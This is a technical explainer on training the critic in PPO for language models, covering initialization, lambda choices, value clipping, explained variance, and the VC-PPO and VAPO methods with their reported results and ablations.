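Stiennon and colleagues initialized the critic from the reward model, a practice Lambert describes as the standard that InstructGPT set and later projects such as Tülu 3 followed. The choice was convenient because the project had already trained the reward model, which has the same architecture as a critic and, in Stiennon and colleagues' case, the same size. Huang and colleagues add that starting from the reward model can greatly improve the first updates to the policy.

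Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, questioned starting the critic from the reward model, because scoring a finished response is a different task from judging every step. When they trained a chat model with seven billion parameters, a critic that started from the supervised model with a random value head gave similar final results to one that started from the reward model. The two differed only early in training. Training the critic alone before PPO began made the run more stable. For chat, the starting point seems to matter less than giving the critic time to learn before the policy depends on it. The result doesn't carry over to long reasoning, where Yuan and colleagues found that starting from a reward model did real harm.

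If a rule checks the answers, there may be no reward model to copy, so the natural choice for the critic is a language model with a new value head. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting the head near zero, since large random predictions lead to huge advantages and unstable updates. It suggests either zeros or random weights with a spread of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the size of the hidden state. If the entries of the hidden state are around 1 in size, the random weights produce predictions with a spread of about 1, which is the entire range of a 0-or-1 score. With zeros, every prediction starts at 0, so if lambda is 1, PPO begins by weighting tokens by the raw score.

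*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) argues that training a reward model and then a critic is redundant, because no new human judgments arrive after the preference data is complete. Its method skips the reward model, trains a value model directly on the preference data, and freezes it while the policy learns. The method matched or beat standard ones on three chat benchmarks. But a frozen value model can't adapt as the policy improves, so its predictions for early prefixes presumably get worse.

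### The target and the loss

The critic learns by regression. For each prefix, the training code computes a target and adjusts the critic to bring its prediction closer. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, give the standard target and loss:

$$\hat G_t = \hat A_t + \hat V_{\text{old}}(s_t), \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\left(\hat V(s_t) - \hat G_t\right)^2$$

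where $\hat V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic's prediction before the update and $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. The advantage estimates how far the return exceeded the old prediction, so adding that prediction back gives an estimate of the return. The target stays fixed during the update.

The lambda in this advantage is the critic lambda, which need not equal the actor lambda. For the earlier five-token response, with a final reward of 1, the targets are:

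| Token | Old prediction | Lambda 0 | Lambda 0.5 | Lambda 0.95 | Lambda 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.925 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.942 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.976 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With lambda at 0, each target before the last prefix is the critic's next prediction, so the critic learns directly from the reward only at the last prefix. With lambda at 1, the old predictions cancel and the target is the observed return, which is also how Zheng and colleagues define it. Because the response here is so short, a lambda of 0.95 gives almost the same targets as 1. In a long response, a lambda of 0.95 would make the targets for early prefixes consist almost entirely of the critic's later predictions.

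The loss averages over tokens, so longer responses count for more. If the critic could predict only a single number for both a correct response of 100 tokens and an incorrect one of 1,000, it would minimize the loss by predicting 0.09, not 0.5.

### How identical targets can teach different values

When gamma and lambda are 1 and a response receives a single final score, that score is the target for every prefix of the response. Li and colleagues point out that the prefixes can still have different true values. The critic can learn these differences because responses to the same prompt take different paths.

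A policy might generate 100 responses to one word problem. In 60 of them, it sets up the right equation, and 48 of these reach the correct answer. In the other 40, it sets up a wrong equation, and only 12 reach the correct answer, after the policy corrects the mistake.

| Prefix | Targets | Targets equal to 1 | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare prompt | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| After the right equation | 60 | 48 | 0.8 |
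| After a wrong equation | 40 | 12 | 0.3 |

The prediction with the lowest squared error for a group of targets is their average. The best prediction therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after the right equation and falls to 0.3 after a wrong one, even though the target never changes within a response. For a score $R$ of 0 or 1 and a prediction $v$, the expected loss at a prefix is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(v - R)^2 \mid s\right] = \left(v - V(s)\right)^2 + V(s)\left(1 - V(s)\right)$$

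The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the loss is lowest when $v$ equals the true value $V(s)$. *Knowing When to Quit* proves that cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, also recovers the true values if the network can represent them.

In practice, the 60 responses would word the right equation in many different ways, and the same long prefix almost never appears twice. The critic therefore has to average by generalizing, learning to give similar predictions to prefixes that affect the final score in similar ways. It has less evidence for this than it has targets, because a batch of 512 responses with 1,000 tokens each has 512,000 targets but only 512 final scores. Critics can fall well short of the ideal. Li and colleagues found that critics' predictions often stay nearly flat along a response while the true values change sharply.

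### Value clipping, learning rates and warm-up

Many implementations also clip the value loss, much as PPO clips the policy's objective. For each prefix, the code uses the larger of two squared errors:

$$\max\left[\left(\hat V - \hat G\right)^2,\; \left(\hat V_{\text{old}} + \text{clip}(\hat V - \hat V_{\text{old}}, -\epsilon, \epsilon) - \hat G\right)^2\right]$$

Clipping the value loss is meant to keep one noisy batch from changing the critic too much. If the old prediction is 0.5, the target is 1 and epsilon is 0.2, the loss stops decreasing once the prediction reaches 0.7, so there is no gradient to move it further. If the prediction has moved away from the target, to 0.2, the unclipped error is the larger one, and its gradient still moves the prediction back toward the target.

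Epsilon is in the units of the reward here, whereas in the policy's objective it limits a ratio of probabilities. An epsilon of 0.2 is a fifth of the range of a 0-or-1 score but can be a small step on a reward model's scale. Huang and colleagues used 0.2 with reward models whose scores could reach 4.5, while their critics began with mostly negative predictions. A prediction that moves by 0.2 per batch takes 43 batches to get from −4 to 4.5. That is a small part of their run of about 1,950 batches, but it would be a long delay in a short run.

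The critic often has a higher learning rate than the policy. Zheng and colleagues used $1.65 \times 10^{-6}$ for the critic, 3.3 times the policy's $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and Hu and colleagues also used a higher rate for the critic. The critic has to track a changing policy, and it can take larger steps because it doesn't generate text that they could directly degrade. Huang and colleagues used $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for both, mainly to keep their setup simple and reproducible. They also multiplied the value loss by 0.1, which probably has little effect with separate networks and the AdamW optimizer.

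"Warm-up" can refer to the learning rate or to the critic. Learning-rate warm-up raises the rate gradually, over the first 10% of steps in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. Critic warm-up, or critic pretraining, trains the critic on the policy's responses while the policy stays fixed. Zheng and colleagues recommend using critic warm-up instead of learning-rate warm-up. They pretrained the critic until its loss was close to zero, but this stopping rule doesn't suit 0-or-1 scores. In the word problem, even an exact critic has an average squared error of 0.24 at the prompt, and a critic could only do better by memorizing the batch.

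*OpenRLHF* (2024), the paper that documents an open-source training library of that name, lists several of the same choices:

| Choice | Zheng and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | *OpenRLHF* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic starts from | Reward model | Reward model | Reward model |
| Critic trains alone first | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Critic's learning rate | 3.3 times the policy's | Same as the policy's | Higher than the policy's |
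| Value clipping | Yes | Yes, at 0.2 | Not listed |

The library combines critic pretraining with learning-rate warm-up instead of choosing between them.

### Explained variance

The most useful single measure of a critic is its explained variance, the share of the variation in the targets that its predictions account for:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\hat G - \hat V)}{\text{Var}(\hat G)}$$

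A critic scores 1 if its predictions match the targets perfectly and 0 if it predicts the same number everywhere. The table compares four critics on four prefixes, each from a different response, with targets of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

| Critic | Predictions | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Informative, but 0.3 too high | 1.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.66 |
| Constant | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
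| Reversed | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | −1.34 |

For the first critic, the errors are 0.1, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.085. The targets have a variance of 0.25, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.085/0.25 = 0.66. The second critic gets the same result because a constant offset doesn't change the variance of the errors. Comparing the average prediction with the average return as well would reveal the offset.

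Even an exact critic can have a low explained variance when most of the outcome still depends on tokens that the policy hasn't sampled yet. In the word problem, an exact critic's explained variance would be 0 at the prompt and 0.25 after the equation.

A high explained variance doesn't prove that the critic judges individual tokens well. Suppose the policy solves one prompt 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.9 at every token of responses to the first prompt and 0.1 at every token of responses to the second has an explained variance of 0.64, but its predictions don't show which tokens helped.

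Explained variance can be even more misleading when it is computed against bootstrapped targets. Suppose a critic picks 0.4 or 0.6 at random for each response and predicts that number at every prefix. Each response has 10,000 tokens, and half of the responses succeed, regardless of the prediction. With a critic lambda of 0.95, nearly all the targets are copies of the critic's own predictions, so its explained variance is 0.97 against those targets but −0.04 against the actual scores. When lambda is below 1, it makes sense to compute explained variance against the observed returns, whatever targets the critic trains on.

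### What a failing critic looks like in the logs

Reward and loss curves are not enough to tell whether training is going well. In Zheng and colleagues' runs with basic PPO, the reward rose and the losses settled, but human and GPT-4 evaluators didn't rate the responses as better. Meanwhile, the responses became longer, the policy drifted far from the reference model, and perplexity fell, meaning the text became more predictable to the model. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring response length, KL divergence and perplexity. These metrics can reveal a collapsing policy but don't show whether the critic caused the collapse, so it also helps to compare the critic's predictions with the observed returns.

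The value loss is hard to interpret without the variance of the returns. If the policy solves 10% of its prompts, a critic that always predicts 0.1 has a loss of 0.09. If the policy improves to 50% and the critic always predicts 0.5, the loss almost triples to 0.25, though the critic is no less informative than before. A loss above the variance of the returns is a clear warning, because always predicting the average return would do better.

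If the critic's average prediction stays below the average return while the policy improves, the critic is learning too slowly, and with lambda at 1 the advantages will be too high on average. A higher critic learning rate or more critic updates per batch may help. If the averages match but explained variance stays near zero across a varied set of prompts, the critic probably isn't distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones.

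For long responses, explained variance is more useful when computed separately for prefixes near the beginning, middle and end. An exact critic's predictions become more informative as the response progresses, as they did after the equation in the word problem. If a trained critic explains no more of the variance in outcomes near the end than at the prompt, its predictions make little use of the response, and the differences in credit it assigns to tokens are mostly noise.

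## Why PPO collapsed on long chains of thought, and value-calibrated PPO

When developers began training models to reason at length, it was still standard to initialize the critic from a reward model and set lambda to 0.95 for both the policy's advantages and the critic's targets, as in training on human feedback. In March 2025, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance Seed reported applying PPO with these settings to a model that already wrote long chains of thought. Soon after training began, the model's accuracy on competition mathematics fell and its responses became much shorter. The team traced the failure to the critic and proposed two fixes, together called value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

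Their model was Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available base model with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on a few dozen examples that put the reasoning between tags and the answer after it. They then trained it on past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), plus some difficult problems they constructed. They used a rule to score each final answer 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. Gamma was 1 and beta was 0, so this score was the only reward.

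The rule did not evaluate the reasoning, so a short solution and a long one with the same answer earned the same score. Yuan and colleagues inferred that the pressure toward short responses had to come from the advantages.

### Value-initialization bias

To find the source of this pressure, they plotted the critic's predictions and the resulting advantages against token position. Near the beginning of a response, the predictions were lower and the advantages were higher.

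Yuan and colleagues attribute this to how reward models learn. A reward model trains only on its output at the end-of-text token, so training doesn't determine its outputs at earlier positions. They argue that these earlier outputs tend to be lower the more of the response is missing. A critic initialized with the same weights therefore has value-initialization bias, meaning that its predictions rise along a response even when the chance of success stays the same. Each TD residual includes the change in the prediction across one token, so this rise adds a small positive amount to every residual, and GAE sums these amounts.

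Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and earns a score of 0 or 1. The true value is 0.5 at every prefix, so only the last token decides the outcome. The critic's predictions rise evenly from 0 before the first token to 0.5 before the last, or by about 0.0005 per token. This gives the following advantages:

| Token | Lambda 1, correct response | Lambda 1, wrong response | Lambda 0.95, correct response | Lambda 0.95, wrong response |
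|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 501 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 900 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.500 | −0.500 |

With an exact critic and a lambda of 1, every token would have an advantage of 0.5 in a correct response and −0.5 in a wrong one. The biased critic adds an error of 0.5 to the advantage at the first token, 0.25 at the halfway point, and 0 at the last token.

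With a lambda of 0.95, GAE adds up the equivalent of 20 residuals of 0.0005, so the spurious part of the advantage is only about 0.01 for most tokens. But that is nearly all of their advantage, because the final score contributes very little to it. The spurious part is larger than the score's contribution for any token more than 76 places from the end. The first 923 tokens of a wrong response therefore have positive advantages, and PPO reinforces most of them about as strongly as tokens at the same positions in a correct response.

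Far from the end, only the slope of the critic's predictions matters here, not their level. Predictions that rose from −1 to −0.5, which is possible with Yuan and colleagues' scores, would also add about 0.01.

### From biased advantages to short responses

Yuan and colleagues argue that responses became shorter because the policy came to favor early tokens, which had the most positive advantages. They observed the link between position and advantage, and found that response length no longer collapsed once they had pretrained the critic. They did not test whether the higher advantages made the policy favor early tokens, and the argument for that step is incomplete. An error that depends only on position is the same for every token the policy could choose at a given prefix, so it acts as part of the baseline and doesn't change the expected update. For example, adding 0.5 to the first token's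 advantage makes the update noisier, but it doesn't favor one first token over another.

The error does cause harm when the choice of token affects how soon the response ends. Suppose the policy in the example is halfway through, where the critic predicts 0.25. The policy can finish at once or continue for another 500 tokens, with a 0.5 chance of success either way.

| Lambda | Average advantage of finishing | Average advantage of continuing |
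|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

If the policy finishes, it receives the actual score, which is on average 0.25 above the critic's prediction. If it continues, its advantage at a lambda of 0.95 depends mostly on the critic's next few predictions, which are almost as low as the current one. PPO would therefore learn to finish early, even if finishing lowered the chance of success to 0.3, because the advantage of finishing would be 0.05, compared with 0.01 for continuing.

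This calculation supports Yuan and colleagues' conclusion, but it shows the low lambda to be as responsible as the critic's starting point. With lambda at 1, the same critic would create no preference for finishing. Responses did grow longer in Hu and colleagues' runs, which used a lambda of 1 and no critic pretraining, but this is only a partial check because their critic didn't start from a reward model.

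Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, give a different account of how PPO changes response length. They average the policy loss over the tokens of a response and show that, for a lambda below 1, the main term in the average advantage is

$$\frac{r - \hat V(s_T)}{T\,(1-\lambda)}$$

where $r$ is the final reward and $\hat V(s_T)$ is the prediction before the last token. If the numerator is negative, the loss is smaller for longer responses, so they conclude that PPO favors long responses after failures and short ones after successes. As a test, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response earned −0.5, and the loss fell as the responses grew longer.

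This account seems to predict the wrong direction for Yuan and colleagues' baseline. The training problems were hard and wrong answers earned −1, so failures probably dominated early on, and responses should have grown rather than shrunk. The worked example suggests why the prediction fails. Fatemi and colleagues treat changes in the critic's predictions as a small error term, but in a wrong response in the example, the main term is −0.01 and the rise in the predictions adds almost exactly 0.01, so the two nearly cancel. Also, even if longer responses have a lower loss, it doesn't follow that the gradient favors length, because the optimizer changes token probabilities while the sampled responses stay fixed.

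It is also unclear whether shorter responses caused the fall in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues infer that they did from earlier findings that longer outputs go with better performance on complex reasoning. Fatemi and colleagues report the opposite pattern within a single distilled seven-billion-parameter model, whose correct responses on AIME 2024 averaged 6,953 tokens and whose incorrect ones averaged 14,576. But harder problems lead to both longer responses and more failures, so this doesn't show that cutting a response short is harmless. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from ByteDance Seed, gives a more direct reason to blame the short responses. Its baseline PPO model also collapsed, and ended up answering questions without reasoning.

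### Reward decay in the critic's targets

Yuan and colleagues also argue that a lambda of 0.95 keeps the critic from quickly correcting a bad starting point. With this lambda, the final score of a long response has almost no weight in the targets for early prefixes, which consist mostly of the critic's own later predictions.

In the 1,000-token example, the true value before the first token is 0.5 and the critic predicts 0. With a critic lambda of 1, the target is the final score, which averages 0.5, but with a critic lambda of 0.95, the target averages only 0.01. Even if the critic fitted its targets perfectly after every batch, its first prediction would rise by about 0.01 per batch and need around 50 batches to get close to 0.5. If the same climb took place over 10,000 tokens, it would need about 500. Accurate values spread backwards from the end of the response at roughly 20 tokens per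 batch, and the policy trains on biased advantages in the meantime.

A real critic uses the same weights at every position, so a correction learned near the end may reach early prefixes sooner than this, but it may also spread in unhelpful ways. Yuan and colleagues point out that training a critic on its own predictions is a semi-gradient method. The optimizer treats the target as fixed even though it depends on the critic, and such methods tend to be unstable. With lambda at 1, the critic's training is ordinary regression on observed scores.

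A lower lambda would reduce noise in the targets, but Yuan and colleagues doubt that the critic needs this reduction when each response receives a single score.

In the original GAE experiments, Schulman and colleagues had already trained the policy and the critic with different lambdas, fitting the critic to full returns while the policy used a lambda below 1. They also tried using the policy's lambda for the critic's targets and noticed no difference in performance. The choice may matter more for text, where a low-lambda target for an early prefix contains almost no observed reward.

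### The two repairs

The first repair, value pretraining, gives the critic better weights before reinforcement learning begins:

1. Freeze the policy, normally the fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning will start from.
2. Sample responses from it continuously and score them.
3. Train the critic with a lambda of 1, so that the target for every prefix is the observed return.
4. Continue until the value loss and the explained variance indicate that the critic has converged.
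5. Save the critic and load it at the start of later training runs.

Yuan and colleagues write that both measures should become low enough, but a better critic has a higher explained variance. Because the policy is frozen, the true values don't change while the critic learns them. Researchers can also reuse a saved critic in several experiments that start from the same policy.

The value loss fell in two stages during pretraining. It dropped quickly at first, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as the critic adjusting to the range of the scores. It then declined more slowly, and they think the critic learned which tokens were more promising during this stage. If they are right, a brief warm-up that only gets the predictions onto the right scale is too short.

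Pretraining can't keep the critic accurate once the policy starts to change, but researchers still use it. *S3AC* (2026) pretrains a critic on responses from policies of different strengths. Early in training, this critic was more accurate than one pretrained only on the initial policy's responses, though the gap narrowed later. In a small-scale test, Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from warming up the critic.

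The second repair, which Yuan and colleagues call decoupled GAE, applies throughout training. For each batch, the code runs the GAE calculation twice on the same rewards and predictions:

1. It uses the actor lambda, 0.95 in their main recommendation, to compute the advantages for the policy update.
2. It uses the critic lambda, which is 1, to compute the targets for the critic update.

For the five-token response used earlier to explain GAE, the policy would train on advantages of 0.42, 0.34, 0.68, 0.29 and 0.20, while the critic's target would be 1 at every prefix. The extra computation is negligible because the critic doesn't have to process the text again.

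Yuan and colleagues kept the actor lambda below 1 to reduce noise in the policy update. Training a large model is expensive, and noisier advantages yield less progress from the same number of responses.

### Results

The team ran most comparisons with a context length of 8,000 tokens (8k) and the final comparison with GRPO at 16,000 (16k). Besides AIME, they tested the models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on programming problems from Codeforces. Pass@1 is the percentage of single attempts that succeed, and pass@32 is the percentage of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

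| Method | Context | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@32 | GPQA pass@1 | Codeforces pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8k | 5.6 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| GRPO | 8k | 35.8 | 63.0 | – | – |
| VC-PPO without separate lambdas | 8k | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| VC-PPO | 8k | 41.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
| GRPO | 16k | 38.9 | 70.0 | 49.4 | 12.6 |
| VC-PPO | 16k | 48.8 | 73.3 | 48.8 | 12.8 |

According to the paper's introduction, the two techniques raised PPO's AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0. The baseline used a context length of 8k and the result used 16k, for which the paper's table lists 48.8. With 8k for both, the score rose from 5.6 to 41.9. That is still a large improvement, but about seven points of the reported gain come from the longer context.

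VC-PPO beat GRPO by almost ten points on AIME pass@1 at 16k, but the other differences were much smaller. Most of the pass@32 figures are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that the test had 30 problems and that VC-PPO's 3.3-point lead on pass@32 amounts to one problem. VC-PPO seems to have solved about as many problems as GRPO, but more reliably. GRPO did slightly better on GPQA, and the two were practically equal on Codeforces. Yuan and colleagues attribute this pattern to the training data, which was mostly mathematics.

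They also compare their 48.8 with DeepSeek's 47.0 from the same base, but acknowledge that this isn't fully fair because DeepSeek didn't publish its training data. Hu and colleagues reached 48.1 from that base with neither of the two repairs, so there are other ways to avoid the collapse.

### What the ablations separate

Yuan and colleagues write that they ran ablations, removing pretraining and separate lambdas in turn to measure each component's contribution, and that performance dropped both times. However, their results include a row for VC-PPO without separate lambdas but none for VC-PPO without pretraining.

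The experiment on the length of pretraining comes closest:

| Measure | 50 pretraining steps | 100 pretraining steps | 150 pretraining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME pass@1 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| AIME pass@32 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| GPQA pass@1 | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Codeforces pass@1 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

These scores are lower than the full method's 41.9 because they come from only 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Going from 50 to 100 pretraining steps improved every measure, so a brief warm-up does appear insufficient. Yuan and colleagues suggest that 150 steps might cause overfitting, but only AIME pass@1 fell at that point. The other three measures hardly moved, so the drop could equally be noise. The experiment also has no run with zero pretraining steps, so we can't tell whether the collapse returns when only pretraining is missing. *VAPO* later made this comparison in a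 method with several other changes, which scored 60 on AIME 2024 with pretraining and 11 without it.

The row without separate lambdas is ambiguous in a way that affects its interpretation. Removing decoupled GAE could mean that both lambdas return to 0.95 or that both are 1. The scores point to the latter. On AIME pass@1, AIME pass@32 and GPQA, they are identical to those of a run from another experiment with the actor lambda at 1 and the critic lambda at 1. Only the Codeforces score differs, at 9.9 against 8.4. If both lambdas were 1, the published comparisons break down like this:

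| Run | Critic pretraining | Critic lambda | Actor lambda | AIME pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO without separate lambdas | Yes | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | Below 1 | 41.9 |

The step from 5.6 to 29.4 then changes three things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The step from 29.4 to 41.9 changes only the actor lambda. No experiment then isolates the effect of reward decay in the critic's targets, because every run with pretraining also has a critic lambda of 1. The theoretical argument for a critic lambda of 1 is strong, but a run with a pretrained critic and both lambdas at 0.95 would have tested it directly.

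### The choice of actor lambda

Yuan and colleagues did vary the actor lambda by itself, with the critic lambda fixed at 1:

| Measure | Actor lambda 0.9 | Actor lambda 0.95 | Actor lambda 0.99 | Actor lambda 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME pass@1 | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| AIME pass@32 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA pass@1 | 48.1 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 46.9 |
| Codeforces pass@1 | 11.7 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

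Every tested lambda below 1 outperformed 1 on all four measures. The results for 0.95 and 0.99 are too close to rank, and Yuan and colleagues recommend any value of at least 0.95 but below 1. The scores in the full method's main result nearly match those in the 0.99 column, so they probably came from a lambda of 0.99 rather than the stated 0.95.

The length of the responses explains the large drop between 0.99 and 1. With a lambda of 0.99, the final residual has a weight of about $10^{-22}$ at the first token of a 5,000-token response. For nearly all tokens, 0.99 therefore works much more like 0.95 than like 1. The policy learns from changes in the critic's predictions over the next hundred tokens or so, and hardly at all from the score.

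With a lambda of 0.9, GAE looks only about ten tokens ahead, so except near the end of each response, the policy had almost nothing to learn from but short-range changes in the critic's predictions. It still did better than with a lambda of 1. This would be hard to explain if those changes were mostly noise, so the pretrained critic must have contained some useful information about individual parts of a response.

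These results appear to contradict the comparisons by Ahmadian and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and DeepSeek, in which a lambda of 1 beat 0.95. The quality of the critic most likely explains the difference. Yuan and colleagues trained their critic on full returns both before and after they began updating the policy, so bootstrapping from it introduced less error. Batch size may also have mattered, since Hu and colleagues' large batches already removed much of the noise. Later work can avoid some of this confusion by setting the actor and critic lambdas separately, as Wang and colleagues do when they vary the actor lambda and keep the critic lambda at 1.

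Yuan and colleagues suggest more generally that the critic's regression tolerates noisy targets better than the policy gradient tolerates noisy advantages. The table supports the claim about the policy, since performance improved when the policy's advantages became less noisy. For the critic, the experiments show only that it can learn from noisy targets, because no run isolates the effect of a lower critic lambda.

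### Whether a separately trained critic adds bias

Yuan and colleagues also argue mathematically for separate lambdas. They claim that the policy gradient can use an arbitrary value function, trained with any lambda, "without introducing additional bias". Taken literally, this is wrong when the actor lambda is below 1.

Their derivation starts from the advantage written as a weighted average of estimates that look different numbers of tokens ahead. With $D$ tokens left in the response and gamma at 1, this is

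$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{D-1}\lambda^{k-1} G_t^{(k)} + \lambda^{D-1} G_t^{(D)} - \hat V(s_t)$$

Here $G_t^{(k)}$ is the sum of the next $k$ rewards plus the critic's prediction after them, $\hat V(s_{t+k})$. The last estimate, $G_t^{(D)}$, reaches the end of the response and contains only observed rewards. Yuan and colleagues then remove $\hat V(s_t)$, which is valid because it depends only on the prefix and so acts as a baseline. They conclude that the choice of value function doesn't affect the bias. But the remaining terms still contain predictions for later prefixes, which include the sampled token, so the proof about baselines doesn't cover those predictions.

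An extreme case makes the problem clear. Suppose the critic predicts 0 everywhere and the response earns a single final score $R$. The advantage is then

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t} R$$

This is the return that a discount of $\gamma = \lambda$ would give. With an actor $\lambda$ of 0.95, a useless critic would therefore make $\lambda$ act as a very steep discount, and PPO would train the model toward quick answers over careful ones even though $\gamma$ is 1. So not every value function is acceptable.

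A weaker version of the claim does hold. GAE depends on the critic only through its predictions, so training the critic with a different lambda does not in itself bias the policy gradient. Any bias comes from errors in the predictions, and training the critic on full returns is a reasonable way to reduce those errors.

Qi and colleagues write that unless a language model's critic is exact at every prefix the policy visits, its errors bias the advantage relative to the estimate with a lambda of 1. The original GAE paper had already made this point about inaccurate predictions. Qi and colleagues still adopt separate lambdas for the policy and the critic, to keep the lower noise for the policy while removing bootstrapping from the critic's targets.

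The actor lambda experiment therefore supports Yuan and colleagues' method better than the derivation does. With their pretrained critic, the benefit of lower noise at a lambda of 0.95 or 0.99 outweighed the harm from the added bias.

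## Repairs after value-calibrated PPO: length-dependent lambda, bounded values and better-informed critics

Yuan and colleagues used the same actor lambda for every response. At a lambda of 0.95, GAE has a horizon of about 20 tokens, whether the response is a short answer or a 10,000-token chain of thought. A month later, in April 2025, ByteDance Seed published *VAPO*, which sets lambda for each response according to its length. Later recipes adopted this rule with very different settings and also changed the critic's output, loss and inputs.

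### Length-dependent lambda

The weights that GAE gives to successive residuals are $1, \lambda, \lambda^2$ and so on, and they add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$. *VAPO* makes this total proportional to the length $L$ of the response:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

Alpha is roughly GAE's horizon as a fraction of the response length. If alpha is 0.05, lambda is 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000, which gives horizons of about 50 and 500 tokens respectively.

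The rule fixes how much of the final score reaches the first token directly. The final residual is $L-1$ tokens away from it, so its weight is

$$\lambda^{L-1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}\right)^{L-1} \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

For small $x$, $\log(1-x)$ is close to $-x$, so the logarithm of the weight is about $-L/(\alpha L) = -1/\alpha$, which does not depend on the length. By the same argument, the weight at a token a distance $d$ from the end is about $e^{-d/(\alpha L)}$.

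| Alpha | Used by | Weight of the final residual at the first token | Share of tokens where its weight is at least 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | *VAPO* | 0.000000002 | 23% |
| 0.1 | – | 0.00005 | 46% |
| 0.4 | Qi and colleagues | 0.08 | 100% |
| 1.5 | *S3AC* | 0.51 | 100% |

With VAPO's alpha of 0.05, the first token still gets almost no direct signal from the score. In a 10,000-token response, however, about the last 2,300 tokens get a noticeable direct signal, compared with the last 90 at a fixed lambda of 0.95. For responses shorter than 400 tokens, the rule gives a lambda below 0.95, and at 20 tokens it gives zero.

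*VAPO* justifies the rule by saying that a fixed lambda gives short responses too much variance and long ones too much bias, even with a perfect critic. The claim about a perfect critic is wrong, because with one, every fixed lambda gives the correct expected gradient. The better justification for the rule is that critics are inaccurate.

A length-dependent lambda can add a small bias even when the critic is exact, because the final length depends on tokens that the policy hasn't sampled yet. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5, and 500 tokens later the policy either finds a short solution, which ends correctly at 1,000 tokens, or starts a long one, which fails at 10,000. The residual at this fork is +0.5 or −0.5. With an alpha of 0.05, its weight in the advantage estimate 500 tokens earlier is 0.00004 for the short response and 0.37 for the long one. The weighted residuals average about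 −0.09, when they should cancel. PPO would slightly discourage tokens that lead to such a fork, compared with tokens that lead to the same chance of success in some other way. The size of this effect depends on how strongly length and correctness are related.

### VAPO's results

The VAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model that Yuan and colleagues had used, with seven changes to PPO. Two were value pretraining and separate lambdas, and the third was length-dependent lambda. The other four concern the policy update and the sampling:

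- The upper clipping limit is 0.28 instead of 0.2, which leaves unlikely tokens more room to become likelier.
- The policy loss averages over all tokens in the batch, so long responses count for more.
- An extra loss, with a weight of 0.1, trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses.
- Each batch has 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, instead of one response to each of 8,192.

The model scored 60.4 on AIME 2024 within 5,000 steps. DAPO, a critic-free method related to GRPO, had reached 50 from the same base, and DeepSeek's GRPO model had reached 47. Three repetitions all peaked between 60 and 61. The team also removed each change in turn:

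| Removed from the full method | AIME 2024 score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | – |
| Value pretraining | 11 | 49 |
| Separate lambdas | 33 | 27 |
| Length-dependent lambda | 45 | 15 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46 | 14 |
| Loss averaged over tokens | 53 | 7 |
| Imitation of correct responses | 54 | 6 |
| Several responses per prompt | 55 | 5 |

The drops add up to 123 points, but the seven changes together raised the score by only 55, from 5 to 60. The drops can't be read as separate contributions because some of the changes depend on others. For example, good advantage estimates are of little use if the run has already collapsed.

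The run without separate lambdas helps answer whether a pretrained critic still needs a critic lambda of 1, which the VC-PPO experiments left open. *VAPO* attributes the 27-point drop to the decay of the final score, which suggests that the critic in this run had gone back to bootstrapped targets. The paper doesn't specify the lambda that the policy and critic shared, so the test is slightly imperfect, but the drop is large.

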